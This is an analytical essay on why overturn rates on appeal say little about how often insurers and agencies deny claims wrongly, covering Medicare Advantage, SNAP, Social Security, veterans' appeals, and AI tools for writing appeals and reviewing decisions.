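The share of all denials that would have been overturned on appeal depends on how much more often patients with winning cases appeal than patients with losing ones. If half of the nursing denials would have been overturned, the reported figures imply that patients with winning cases appealed 34% of the time and the rest 1.8% of the time, a ratio of 19 to one. If only 30% would have been overturned, the ratio must have been 44 to one. Such a large difference is possible, because hospital discharge staff see many denials and may learn which ones insurers reverse. But if appealing depended mainly on whether the patient had a relative with the energy to pursue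 it, the share of denials that would have been overturned would be close to 95%.

The share of denials that are wrong can be far lower than the share overturned on appeal. The inspector general's expert reviewers found errors in 13% of the Medicare Advantage prior authorization denials whose case files they examined, according to APTA (2022), the physical therapists' association. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), from the health policy research organization KFF, reports that in every year from 2019 to 2024, insurers in the same program overturned more than 80% of the denials that patients appealed. Part of the difference comes from who appeals, so only a random sample of denials can give an estimate of the error rate instead of wide limits. The rest comes from reversals of denials that were correct when the insurer made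 them.

### The "90% error rate" of nH Predict

Zachary (2026), in *[ICYMI] Your Denial Doesn’t Have to Be Correct*, recounts the allegation by plaintiffs in the UnitedHealth case that over 90% of appealed claim denials and over 80% of appealed prior authorization denials were reversed. Both numbers are overturn rates, which count only the denials that patients appealed. If an insurer issues 1,000 denials, ten patients appeal and nine win, the overturn rate is 90%, but the share of denials that would be reversed if everyone appealed could be anything from 0.9% to 99.9%.

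An error rate for nH Predict would also have to measure the difference between the days of care it predicts and the days a patient needs, because the software only estimates the length of a stay. The denial is a later decision, which UnitedHealth says its physicians make. A prediction that is off by one day could still be followed by a disastrous denial, and one that is off by ten days could have no effect if the coordinator ignored it. The plaintiffs' allegation could therefore be true whether or not nH Predict's forecasts are accurate.

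### Why a reversed denial may have been correct

An insurer may decide correctly on the file it has and reverse the decision when the file changes. Suppose a hospital requests a nursing stay but leaves out the therapist's notes. The insurer refuses because nothing in the file shows that the patient needs daily skilled care. The hospital appeals, attaches the notes and wins. The patient may also have got worse since the refusal and now qualify.

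In Medicare's review of home health claims in six states, the contractor's accuracy rate was 97.7% in the 2024 fiscal year, according to LeadingAge, an association of nonprofit providers of care for older people. Yet 51.6% of the denials that providers appealed were overturned, up from 35.4% a year earlier. CMS said the most common reason for the reversals was new documentation, Home Health Line reports. The accuracy rate would prove little without that explanation, because reviewers approved 97% of the requests that providers made before billing. A contractor that correctly approves 97 of 100 requests and wrongly denies two of the other three is 98% accurate overall but wrong in two-thirds of its denials.

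Insurers may also reverse a denial on appeal to avoid an independent review. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there hurts the plan's star rating, the quality score that Medicare publishes. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) suggests that insurers who expect few appeals may prefer to reverse the denials that are appealed. An insurer following this strategy could overturn nearly every appealed denial without deciding that any of them was wrong, but it would still be exploiting the patients who don't appeal.

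The second reader may also apply a different standard. APTA notes that the inspector general's 2022 review traced some wrong denials to clinical criteria that are not part of Medicare's coverage rules. A nurse who applied such a criterion would have followed the insurer's manual correctly, but the denial would still have been wrong under Medicare's rules. Unlike a reversal due to a missing document, this kind of reversal exposes a faulty rule, and the same rule will have produced other wrongful denials among people who never appealed.

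### The insurers' reply

AHIP, the insurers' trade association, objected that the inspector general had not separated administrative denials from medical ones. Its examples of administrative denials include missing documents, out-of-network providers and services the plan excludes (Connole, 2026, *OIG MA Report Draws Health Plan Ire, but Expert Wants Transparency*). AHIP added that insurers often reverse a denial because the doctor's office later sends information it had left out. Better Medicare Alliance (2026), another industry group, replied that the data are from 2024 and that insurers have since eliminated about 6.5 million prior authorizations.

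New documents submitted on appeal can explain a reversal, but the published figures don't show how many reversals they explain. This explanation also doesn't fully excuse the insurers. In the 2022 review, HHS OIG found that insurers had called some requests under-documented when the file already contained enough records to support them. And if UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of its appealed nursing denials because nearly every appeal contained a decisive new document, its request process was failing to obtain that document the first time, and a better form or a phone call might have prevented the denial.

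Requiring fewer authorizations helps patients who no longer need one, but it doesn't make the remaining decisions more accurate. AHIP also cited evidence of wasteful spending on rehabilitation, including a 2018 estimate that Medicare had paid $5.7 billion for care that was not reasonable and necessary. That evidence supports having some kind of review, but it doesn't show whether these denials were right.

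Miranda Yaver, the health policy researcher who criticized the WISeR pilot, suggested to Connole that insurers should have to explain each reversal. This would take little effort, since the person who reverses a denial already knows why. If 2,000 of the 2,313 reversals had rested on new documents, the insurers would have a strong answer to the inspector general, but they would have none if that many had rested on evidence already in the file.

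Even when the first refusal is justified, the patient loses time. People who appealed a nursing denial waited around six days for an answer, and 17% waited ten days or more, according to the Medicare Rights Center's *Medicare Advantage Plans Often Inappropriately Deny Access to Skilled Nursing Care*. Many wait in a hospital bed, and they can be charged for each day.

### Other services and other insurers

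The HHS inspector general's companion report, *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, covers two more expensive services. Long-term care hospitals treat patients with several serious conditions, often for weeks, and inpatient rehabilitation facilities provide intensive therapy, for example after a stroke. The appeal rates in the table and the figures for Medicare Advantage as a whole come from KFF. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

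| Service | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals overturned | Denials that would fall if all were appealed | Reversals per 100 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing, June 2024 | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% to 99% | 2.1 |
| Inpatient rehabilitation, June 2024 | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% to 82% | 7.2 |
| Long-term care hospital, June 2024 | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% to 77% | 8.4 |
| All Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% to 98% | 0.7 |

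Skilled nursing has by far the highest overturn rate of the three services, the 95% that made the headlines, but the fewest reversals per request. Long-term care hospitals have the most, although their overturn rate is 36%. For every 100 patients whose doctors requested a long-term care hospital, at least eight received a denial that the insurer later reversed, four times as many as for skilled nursing.

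Insurers differ widely in how often they overturn their own denials on appeal. For inpatient rehabilitation, Blue Cross Blue Shield of Michigan overturned 86% of appealed denials and Humana 14%. CVS Health denied 80% of requests for long-term care hospitals and overturned only 10% of the denials that were appealed. That low rate could mean that CVS denies carefully, or that it repeats its errors on appeal, since the insurer itself reviews the first appeal. naviHealth denied 73% of the long-term care hospital requests and 68% of the rehabilitation requests it processed, higher rates than those of insurers' own staff or other contractors, according to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*.

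The newest national figures are for 2025, the first year for which federal rules required insurers to publish them on their websites. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that the largest insurers overturned 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 47% in privately managed Medicaid (the program for people with low incomes), and 43% in plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace. The 67% doesn't show an improvement from 2024, when the figure was 80.7%, because it leaves out urgent requests and smaller insurers.

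Comparing overturn rates across the three markets can also be misleading. Only Medicare Advantage sends every upheld denial to an independent reviewer, and the inspector general has suggested that this makes insurers examine appeals more carefully. A higher overturn rate may therefore result from a better appeal system rather than worse first decisions.

Insurers don't have to publish how many appeals they received, so nobody can use the 2025 percentages to calculate limits like those in the table. An insurer that reports overturning 0% of appealed decisions may have rejected 5,000 appeals or received none.

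### Independent reviewers in New York

Patients in New York who lose their appeals to the insurer can take the case to outside experts. These experts overturned 38% of the denials they reviewed in 2019 and almost 53% in 2025, according to a Healthcare Dive report on a study by Joseph Dov Bruch of the University of Chicago and colleagues. Their reversals are better evidence of error than an insurer's reversals of its own denials, because outside experts don't have star ratings that could influence their decisions.

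The rise coincided with insurers' growing use of algorithms, but the study did not examine what caused it. Doctors may have learned to write better appeals, or the mix of treatments may have shifted toward those that reviewers usually grant. Reviewers overturned more than 78% of home health denials, for instance, compared with just over half of those for prescription drugs.

Insurers can also change the external overturn rate without changing their first decisions. Suppose 200 patients appeal, half of them with good cases. If the insurer concedes 80 of the good cases on internal appeal, the outside experts receive 20 good cases and 100 weak ones, and overturn 17%. If it concedes none, they overturn 50%. A rising external rate may therefore mean that insurers are conceding fewer good cases on internal appeal, not that their first decisions have got worse.

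The number of cases also rose, from 4,128 in 2019 to 9,805 in 2025 (Clark, 2026), though the real increase may be smaller. The data run from May 31, 2019, to December 10, 2025, according to ACDIS's *Insurance denials overturned at high rates by independent review experts*. If the 2019 figure covers only the last seven months of that year, the annual rate rose by roughly half, from about 7,000 to 10,400.

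### Who appeals, and why few do

Denial letters often arrive when people are least able to deal with them. Someone who needs a nursing facility is in a hospital bed, may have trouble remembering things and may depend on relatives who have never seen an insurance appeal. Callers to the Medicare Rights Center's helpline often don't know how to begin an appeal or can't wait for its outcome. The letters can also contain incomplete or incorrect information, a problem for which Medicare cited 45% of the insurance contracts it audited in 2015, according to an earlier HHS OIG report.

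The effort of appealing discourages people with good cases too. A patient who faces a $300 bill and six hours of phone calls may sensibly give up even if she is sure to win. People's Action (2025), an advocacy group, found that in New York successful internal appeals involved larger bills than unsuccessful ones, and concluded that insurers deny expensive claims more aggressively. Another possibility is that hospitals put their best staff on their largest bills.

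Whether a denial is reversed may depend as much on representation as on the merits. Hospitals have money at stake when a bill is denied, and they have offices for fighting denials. *Variation in medical claim denials*, an analysis of billing data, found that Medicare Advantage insurers initially denied 20% of inpatient bills but later reversed 58.5% of those denials, leaving 8.3% of bills unpaid. The comparable figure for prior authorization, also as a share of all denials and not just appealed ones, is about 9%. Billing denials are easier to reverse because they often involve a code that a clerk can correct. Still, a hospital that has already treated the patient will pursue its money, while a patient who has not yet been treated may go without care.

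Appeal rates also vary by insurer. In 2024, members appealed 1.6% of denials in Kaiser's Medicare Advantage plans and 19.9% in CVS's. Kaiser mostly runs its own hospitals and works with an affiliated medical group, so doctors there may settle disagreements with colleagues before anyone files an appeal. In the marketplace plans, patients appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims and insurers upheld 66% of the appealed denials, according to KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024*. With so few appeals, the limits on the error rate are so wide that they show almost nothing about the other 99% of denials.

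Popular advice often omits this problem. Potter (2026), in *Half of Denials Get Reversed*, summarizes a Bloomberg analysis in which patients of five large insurers won about half of their appeals in 2025, and calls appealing a coin flip. Those were the odds for people who appealed, and someone deciding whether to appeal may have much better or worse odds, depending on what is in her file. Potter's advice to appeal may still be right, since a one-in-five chance of securing a $16,000 nursing stay is worth an afternoon of work.

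### Appeals written with AI

Language models make appeals easier to write. A patient can give a chatbot the denial letter, her medical records and the plan's rules, and get back an appeal that addresses the stated reason for the denial. In *How AI Can Help You Appeal Health Insurance Denials*, Semuels (2026) tells patients that they can use AI to fight back, since insurers use it to deny care. That is reasonable advice for someone who would otherwise not appeal, as long as she checks the letter for invented facts and rules.

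It is harder to say how much the AI improves her chances. Companies that sell appeal-writing tools have a reason to advertise their success rates, but those rates need to be compared with how often other people win similar appeals. If a company's customers won 80% of their Medicare Advantage appeals, they would be doing no better than the average appellant in 2024, and if they won 80% of appeals against UnitedHealth's nursing denials, they would be doing far worse than everyone else. A company can also raise its rate by turning away weak cases, or by counting only the customers who report back, who are more likely to be pleased.

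The official figures don't fill this gap, because federal rules require insurers to report the share of denials they overturned but not who or what wrote the appeals. An independent test would randomly give half of the people who want to appeal the tool and the other half an ordinary template, then follow every case to the end, including those that people abandon. The tool's main benefit might be that more people finish their appeals, even if a finished appeal is no more likely to succeed.

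If AI leads to many new appeals, overturn rates will probably fall, and insurers may present this as proof that their denials have improved. Suppose that the appeal rate for nursing denials doubles from 18% to 36% and that 60% of the additional appeals succeed. The overturn rate, which is the most quoted number, drops from 95% to about 78%. But insurers now reverse 28% of all denials instead of 17%, so more patients get their care. The upper limit on the share of denials that could be wrong also falls from 99% to 92%, so outsiders know more about the quality of the denials.

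If reviewers receive twice as many appeal letters, each longer and more polished than before, they will either take longer or read less carefully. An insurer or agency could respond by automating the review of appeals as well.

### AI on the appeal body's side

Nevada's unemployment agency has moved in that direction with the tool that drafts its referees' rulings. Claimants mainly need to know whether referees will still catch the agency's mistakes, and people studying errors need to know whether appeal results will still reveal them.

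An appeal works as a check because the second decider is unlikely to make the same mistake as the first. Suppose an agency misreads the rule on leaving a job for medical reasons and wrongly denies 100 people, all of whom appeal. Referees who know the law and write their own rulings might correct 90 of these denials. Now suppose the drafting tool relies on the same misreading, perhaps because its makers gave it the agency's manual, and hurried referees correct only 20 of its drafts. The overturn rate would fall from 90% to 20%, which would look like a great improvement in the agency's first decisions.

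Errors in the tool that are unrelated to the original decision, such as the wrong citations in Nevada's tests, could instead push the overturn rate either way. A wrong citation might lead to the reversal of a correct denial as easily as to the confirmation of a wrong one. Such errors matter more in an appeal than in a first decision, because fewer people will go on to another level of appeal.

An appeal body can guard against both problems by having referees record a provisional outcome before they see the draft. If they then switch to the draft's outcome in only one case out of 100, the tool is mostly saving them typing. Switching in 20 would mean that the drafts are determining outcomes, and someone should read those 20 cases closely. This step would take up a little of the time the agency hoped to save, mainly in the easy cases.

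### Appeals against online platforms

Online platforms have the same selection problem on a far larger scale. They use software for much of the work of removing posts, suspending accounts and rejecting reports about other people's posts. A user who objects is claiming a remedy under the platform's rules. The EU's Digital Services Act, which took full effect in February 2024, gives users at least six months after a decision to complain to the platform free of charge. The platform may not decide these complaints by automated means alone.

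A user can also go to an out-of-court body certified by a national regulator, such as Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin, whether or not she has complained to the platform first. The body's rulings don't bind the platform. Users pay little or nothing because platforms bear most of the cost, but platforms make billions of moderation decisions a year, while out-of-court bodies handle thousands of disputes. If users took one decision in a million to such a body and it reversed all of them, the share of wrong decisions overall could still be anywhere from one in a million to 100%.

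Default rulings can also make the outcomes misleading, a problem with no close parallel in the insurance data. Reviewers have to see a post to judge whether the platform was right to remove it, and often only the platform still has it. When the platform doesn't send it, Appeals Centre Europe can decide for the user by default. Suppose such a body issues 1,000 rulings. In 500, the platform sends nothing and loses by default. In the other 500, reviewers examine the post and side with the user 200 times. The overall overturn rate is 70%, but the rate among the cases reviewers examined is 40%.

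Default rulings are sensible, because without them a platform could defeat every complaint by ignoring it. But they are evidence that the platform didn't cooperate, not that its software misjudged the post. A useful report would separate default reversals from those made after reviewing the post. It would also count the cases in which the platform restored the post before any ruling, because a platform that concedes its clearest mistakes early will have a better record in the cases that remain.

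## Random quality reviews and software that checks decisions

Appeals leave most denials and nearly all approvals unexamined. A quality review of randomly chosen decisions can fill this gap. Suppose 1,000 of an agency's 10,000 denials are wrong, and only 30 of the people wrongly denied appeal. A random sample of 500 denials will contain about 50 wrong ones, nearly all involving people who did not appeal. The agency can sample approvals in the same way. The method works for decisions made by fixed rules, scores, language models or human adjudicators, whose error rate is the natural baseline for judging software.

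### How many cases a sample needs

The precision of a random sample depends mainly on how many cases it contains, and hardly at all on how many the agency decides. If the error rate is p, a sample of n cases measures it, with 95% confidence, to within about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

To measure an error rate of 5% to within one percentage point, an agency therefore needs

n = 1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.01² ≈ 1,825 cases.

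A random sample of about 1,800 cases gives a margin of error of about one percentage point, whether 50,000 claims are decided a year or five million. Reviewing the sample at half an hour per case would take one employee about six months. Halving the margin to half a point takes four times as many cases, about 7,300.

The same sample is much less precise about small groups. If 5% of the sampled claimants needed an interpreter, the sample contains only 91 of them. If their error rate is also 5%, the margin of error is about 4.5 points, so reviewers could not tell whether that rate is the same as everyone else's or nearly twice as high. Measuring it to within one point would take 1,825 cases from this group, and a general sample would need 36,500 cases to include that many. The federal reviews of unemployment decisions, which sample at most 100 cases per state each quarter, have a margin of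 over four points for a whole state.

A sample can also contain no errors by chance. If the true error rate were 1%, this would happen in about 5% of samples of 300, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. A vendor whose tool passes 300 test cases without a mistake can therefore claim only that the tool's error rate is probably below about 1%. In an agency with a million claims a year, an error rate just under 1% could mean nearly 10,000 wrong decisions.

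### Sampling more denials

Denials are often a small share of decisions, so a simple random sample contains few of them. Suppose an agency approves 90,000 claims and denies 10,000, and 15% of the denials are wrong. A simple random sample of 2,000 decisions would include about 200 denials, and the estimated error rate for denials would have a margin of error of five percentage points. If the agency instead sampled 1,000 approvals and 1,000 denials, that margin would shrink to 2.2 points.

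The agency then has to reweight the results. Say reviewers find 30 wrong approvals and 150 wrong denials. That is 180 errors in 2,000 cases, or 9%, but denials make up half of the sample and only a tenth of the agency's decisions. Each sampled approval represents 90 approvals and each sampled denial represents ten denials, so the estimated number of wrong decisions is

30 × 90 + 150 × 10 = 4,200,

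or 4.2% of all 100,000. The margin on this overall figure is slightly wider than with a simple sample (1.0 points instead of 0.9), a small price for knowing much more about denials. The food-stamp program requires something similar. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *7 CFR Part 275 Subpart C* (2023), each state draws one sample of households that receive benefits and a separate one of households that it refused or cut off.

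These margins do not account for reviewers' mistakes. Suppose 2% of decisions are wrong, and reviewers catch 80% of those but also object to 3% of the correct ones. They will report an error rate of about 4.5%, more than twice the true rate, and a larger sample will only narrow the margin around the wrong figure. A second, independent review of some cases can reveal the problem.

### Social Security's review before a decision takes effect

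The Social Security Administration checks a sample of state agencies' initial disability decisions so it can correct mistakes before the decisions take effect. A unit called Disability Quality Review examines the sample. The Social Security Administration's *Quality Review Process* (2026) describes these steps.

Suppose a state agency has decided to refuse a claim from a warehouse worker with a back injury. The reviewer checks that the rules don't exclude this kind of case from review, then reads every document in the file. If the evidence is consistent and sufficient and supports the refusal, she releases the notice. Otherwise, she decides whether to consult a medical or psychological contractor. If they can't agree, the contractor's assessment stays in the file and she must explain in writing why the outcome differs from it.

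Next she classifies the problem. The most serious deficiencies, called Group I, could turn a refusal into an approval or the reverse. Group II deficiencies could change the dates on which the disability began or ended, and technical errors affect neither the outcome nor the dates. For the serious deficiencies, she also records whether the evidence contradicts the decision or the file contains too little evidence to decide. She normally sends a deficient case back to the state agency with an explanation and evaluates the full record again when it returns.

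Two principles restrict what she may treat as a serious error. She must ask whether the evidence supports the adjudicator's decision, not what she would have decided herself. When evidence is missing, she must also consider how likely it would be to reverse the decision.

These principles are reasonable for reviewing the work of staff. But if the warehouse worker's evidence could support either a refusal or an approval, the reviewer should accept whichever decision was made. Two workers with the same injury could then get opposite results, and the agency would record both decisions as accurate.

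### What the 44% figure for food stamps counts

Judging whether AI would make fewer mistakes than officials requires knowing how often officials make them. Magesh and colleagues say that 44% of food-stamp denials are incorrect, a rate that would make almost any software look good by comparison. They cite the US Department of Agriculture's "case and procedural error rate", which was 44% in fiscal year 2022 and 44.5% in 2023.

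That rate does not measure wrongful denials. According to the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates*, a state makes such an error when it takes at least one inaccurate or procedurally incorrect action in denying, suspending or terminating a household's benefits. (SNAP, the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, is the official name for food stamps.) A correct denial with a confusing letter therefore counts as an error, as the New Mexico Health Care Authority's *SNAP Performance Report* (2024) explicitly confirms. The 2023 figures break down as follows, and one case can have several faults:

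| What reviewers checked | Share of cases with a fault |
|---|---|
| The decision itself | 17% inaccurate, 2% insufficient |
| Content of the notice | 18% inaccurate, 15% unclear, 4% without required language |
| Timing of the action | 13% late, 3% early |
| Delivery of the notice | 7% not sent, 4% late |

The better baseline for wrong decisions is therefore 17%. Even that may overstate wrongful denials if it includes households that a state refused for the wrong reason but that were ineligible for a different reason. The choice of baseline matters to software buyers because a vendor whose tool gets 25% of outcomes wrong could advertise far fewer errors than the 44% attributed to officials, even though the tool makes about 50% more wrong decisions than they do.

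The wide definition also makes it hard to compare states. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2024) lists state rates for 2023 ranging from 9% in South Dakota to 87% in Alaska. If a state's computer system leaves a required sentence out of every denial letter, its rate could reach 100% even if every decision was correct. The national rate nearly doubled from 23% in 2016, but without each year's breakdown, nobody can tell whether decisions or letters got worse.

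Advocates have misread the figure too. FRAC (2026), an anti-hunger group, reports a national rate of 43.81% for 2024 and says that in 14 states with rates above 50%, more than half of eligible applicants and participants were wrongly denied or cut off. The rate includes procedural faults, and it covers only households that a state refused or cut off, not everyone who was eligible. If a state approves 900 eligible households and refuses 100 others, and 60 of those refusals contain an error, its rate is 60%, but it has wrongly refused at most 6% of the 1,000 households.

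FRAC is right, though, that the rate omits an important error. If an applicant can't get through to a caseworker for the required interview, the state may deny her for failing to complete it, and reviewers count the denial as proper. A larger sample would not help, because every such file would show a missed interview and a denial that followed the rules. Reviewers would have to check telephone records or call the applicants.

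### Errors in payments, and who counts them

The best-known food-stamp statistic, the payment error rate, is the total dollars that states overpaid and underpaid, divided by all benefits issued. It was 10.62% in fiscal year 2025, according to USDA (2026). FRAC compares this rate with the 44% figure, although that figure is a share of cases, not dollars.

The payment error rate also leaves out small errors. In 2023 the threshold was $54, according to the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) Quality Control Annual Report Fiscal Year 2023* (2025). Such a threshold makes sense for human mistakes, which are often small and partly cancel out. But if a fault in a benefit calculator underpaid 10,000 households by $50 a month, they would lose $6 million a year, and the error rate would not change.

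States review their own samples, and federal staff then re-examine some of the cases to set the official rate. States have a reason to find few errors, since high payment error rates can cost them money. For 2023, the federal check raised the national rate from 11.02% to 11.68%, but it raised New Jersey's from 29.1% to 35.7% and Guam's from 10.3% to 18.0%. An insurer or agency that reports the accuracy of its own AI without a second review could understate its errors in a similar way, and outsiders would have no way to tell.

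Magesh and colleagues also put the error rate in the Department of Labor's workers' compensation system at 20 to 40%, citing a Government Accountability Office (GAO) report on improper payments that they date to 2008. Whatever errors that range includes, it is too old to serve as a baseline for software bought in 2026.

### Human disagreement as a baseline

Disagreement between adjudicators gives some idea of how many decisions were wrong, even when no one can say which were right. GAO's *Social Security Disability* (2017) compared the judges who hear disability appeals, using a statistical model to adjust for differences in their cases. It estimated that a typical claimant's chance of winning could vary by as much as 46 percentage points depending on the judge.

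If one judge grants 70% of typical claims and another grants 24%, they would disagree on at least 46 of the same 100 claims. If each claim has one right answer, one of the judges is wrong every time they disagree, so together they make at least 46 errors in 200 decisions, or 23%. This applies only to judges near the extremes (the 95th and 5th percentiles), and most pairs would disagree less. GAO's model may also have missed some differences between the judges' cases.

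Social Security officials told GAO that such variation was unsurprising because the appeals are complex and judges have a lot of discretion. GAO's *Veterans' Benefits* (2002) reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has similarly acknowledged that equally competent adjudicators could reach different decisions on the same evidence. If they are right, some claims have no single correct answer, and "95% accurate" has no clear meaning for software that decides them. An agency could still measure how often the software agrees with each of several experts who work separately, and compare that with how often the experts agree with each other.

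GAO found that the Social Security Administration ran five kinds of review of judges' decisions, some with similar goals, and spent at least $11 million on them in 2016 without systematically evaluating them. That year it cut back two of them so that staff could help decide claims faster. The agency later compared the reviews, found that their results were consistent and dropped one. It also created a single measure of accuracy for all levels of adjudication, but as of August 2024 it had decided not to publish its performance measures for judges.

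### A randomized test at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

The best evidence on whether quality review prevents errors comes from the Board of Veterans' Appeals, which hears appeals from veterans whom the VA has refused disability benefits. For nearly 15 years, the Board randomly selected 5 to 10% of its judges' draft decisions for review by a team of full-time attorneys. When an attorney found a legal error, she sent the judge a memo so the judge could correct the draft before the Board issued it. The program was supposed to measure accuracy and reduce remands, which are cases that the court above the Board sends back.

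Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019), in *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication*, used the Board's internal records on nearly 600,000 cases to test whether quality review worked. The attorneys read a random selection of drafts, so the reviewed and unreviewed cases should have been alike in every other way. If review improved decisions, veterans should have appealed the reviewed ones less often, or the court should have overturned fewer of them.

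The review had no appreciable effect on appeals or reversals. Sample size cannot explain this result, because 5% of 600,000 cases is 30,000, which is enough to measure a rate of 5% to within a quarter of a percentage point.

The study does not rule out every benefit. All the judges knew that the attorneys might read any draft. If this made the judges more careful with every case, reviewed and unreviewed decisions would have improved equally, and the comparison could not have detected the effect. But the Board was paying for individual corrections, and those did not reduce appeals or reversals.

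The researchers concluded from internal records that the program was probably ineffective by design, because reporting a high accuracy rate conflicted with finding and correcting errors. Stanford Law School's *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans’ Claims System* quotes them as saying the results give a "sobering picture" of an agency's ability to develop such programs internally.

### How a lenient standard produces high accuracy

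Suppose that 300 of every 1,000 drafts contain a flaw serious enough for a court to send the case back. A strict reviewer flags all 300, so the judges can fix them, but the agency reports an accuracy rate of 70%. A lenient reviewer flags only the 60 most obvious. The agency then reports 94%, and 240 flawed decisions go out to veterans. A manager whose success depends on the accuracy rate will prefer the lenient reviewer, although the strict one prevents five times as many errors.

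The Board reported 94% accuracy for 2018, a year in which its output rose by 62%, from 52,661 decisions to 85,288. *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, published by the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, disputes that figure. The study's data stop in 2016, so it did not measure accuracy in 2018 directly, but it did examine how the Board arrived at such figures. David Ames, a co-author who had worked on the program, called the result "an essentially arbitrary number that glossed over quality problems", according to Medical Xpress' *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system* (2019). He thought the attorneys who produced it could have been reducing errors instead.

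According to a later GAO report, the Board still checks a random sample of drafts each month for types of error it defines itself, and it monitors what happens to its decisions in court. GAO found that the Board had not fully assessed why common errors occur. Without that assessment, reviewers may keep correcting the same mistake one draft at a time when the cause is a bad template or a gap in training.

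An agency can test how strict its reviewers are by mixing drafts with known errors into their work. If they pass 40 of 50 such drafts, a 94% accuracy rate based on their reviews is very weak evidence that the agency's decisions are correct. Buyers of AI should ask for the same test, because a vendor can also choose what counts as an error. For a tool that drafts denials, "accurate" might mean that the letter names the right claimant and cites a real regulation, even if it doesn't apply to the claim.

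### Insight, software that checks disability decisions

People can read only a sample of decisions in depth, but software can check all of them for certain faults. Social Security's Insight software does this for disability appeals, looking for about 30 kinds of quality issue. Kurt Glaze, an agency attorney, proposed it in 2015 and has described with colleagues how it works.

A staff member starts the check with a click. Insight first extracts the findings and reasoning from the text of the decision. This is easier than for most legal documents because disability decisions must answer five set questions in order, and staff write them from templates. The software then retrieves facts about the claimant from the agency's databases. Finally, it looks for problems with fixed rules and with statistical models trained on past decisions that people had labeled.

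For example, the rules treat older workers differently, so a decision may cite a regulation that applies only above a certain age. Insight can easily compare the regulation with the claimant's date of birth and flag a mismatch that a tired reader might miss.

Hearing office staff run Insight on draft decisions, when mistakes are still easy to correct. Staff at the Appeals Council, the agency's last level of appeal, run it on decisions judges have already issued, to help find problems before making a recommendation. Insight doesn't decide any part of a case or suggest a remedy, and staff see an on-screen reminder to treat its alerts only as a starting point.

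Insight can check only what the decision and the databases contain. If a judge misreads a scan of the claimant's spine but writes a consistent decision based on that misreading, Insight may find nothing to flag. Glaze and colleagues acknowledge that such tools would need the same information as people to be as accurate. So a decision without alerts has passed about 30 checks but may still be wrong.

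### The evidence on Insight's effects

Social Security tested Insight in early 2017 with appeals staff who volunteered to use it. It found no slowdown in their work, and a large majority of survey respondents considered the feedback accurate and easy to interpret. The agency extended the tool to all appeals staff later that year and to hearing offices in late 2018. Its internal studies associate Insight with better recognition of quality issues and more efficient work.

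This is thin evidence for software that the agency has used for years. Staff who volunteer for a new tool may be more careful or more comfortable with computers than their colleagues. Users can also find an alert accurate even if the fault it flags would not have changed the outcome. Glaze and colleagues concede that formal evaluations of the software's effect on accuracy and remands have been limited. Glaze created the software, and his co-author Gerald Ray was a senior official in the office that developed it, so an independent test would be more convincing than their favorable account.

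The Board of Veterans' Appeals accidentally provided a design for that test. Social Security could hide Insight's alerts in a randomly chosen half of draft decisions for a year, then compare how often claimants in each half appealed and how often the Appeals Council or a court sent their cases back. Experts could also read a random sample from both halves to catch errors that nobody appeals.

The same office also recorded the reason every time the Appeals Council or a court sent a case back, and charted which errors were common in which places. This work may have mattered as much as the software. The office found that nearly all errors were inadvertent. Adjudicators had developed shortcuts that usually gave a result within policy but occasionally did not. The office responded with targeted training and hundreds of changes to its procedures. Clearer procedures also made Insight possible, because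 programmers need a precise statement of a policy to write a rule that checks it.

### Why flags can't replace a random sample

Software that flags likely errors helps reviewers find more of them, but the flagged cases don't show how common errors are across all decisions. Suppose a tool flags 1,000 of 10,000 decisions and reviewers confirm errors in 400. The 40% error rate among flagged cases is far higher than the agency's overall rate. Dividing the 400 errors by all 10,000 decisions gives 4%, which is too low because it leaves out the errors the tool missed.

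To correct this, the agency should also review a random sample of the cases the tool did not flag. If a sample of 500 contains ten errors, the 9,000 unflagged decisions contain about 180. The overall error rate is then about 5.8%, and the tool finds roughly 69% of all errors. An agency that stops sampling unflagged cases can no longer calculate either number, and it won't notice when a change in the law or in the templates makes the tool miss more errors.

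In a 2021 recommendation on quality assurance, the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on their procedures, advised agencies with large caseloads to consider whether AI could "help quality assurance personnel identify potential errors or other quality issues", as quoted by Magesh and colleagues. It also advised them to ask adjudicators for feedback. Ray and Daniel Ho, who co-wrote the chapter on Insight with Glaze, were consultants on the recommendation, so it is not an independent endorsement of Social Security's approach.

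Quality assurance is a sensible place to start using AI, since a false alarm takes a reviewer a few minutes to check and doesn't leave a claimant unable to pay her rent. But if the original decisions followed a manual that misstates the law, checking software built from the same manual would repeat the mistake, as would tools that draft appeal rulings. Human reviewers trained on that manual would repeat it too, so at least some of the people who read the random sample should work from the law itself.

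### Automation of veterans' claims

The VA now faces these problems at the first stage of its claims process. In July 2026, its officials said AI would not replace the people who process claims, while Democrats in Congress worried about staffing levels. Representative Nikki Budzinski of Illinois said some VA employees had reported that claims technologies were producing incorrect information (Robles, 2026, *AI won’t replace human claims processors, VA officials say*).

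The employees' reports deserve attention because employees, unlike the public, can compare the software's output with the veteran's file. But the reports come secondhand, through a politician who opposes the administration, and they don't establish an error rate. Employees are also more likely to notice some errors than others. Anyone who checks the original record can see that a date of service is wrong, but if the software misses one medical report in an 800-page file, the employee may never know the report exists.

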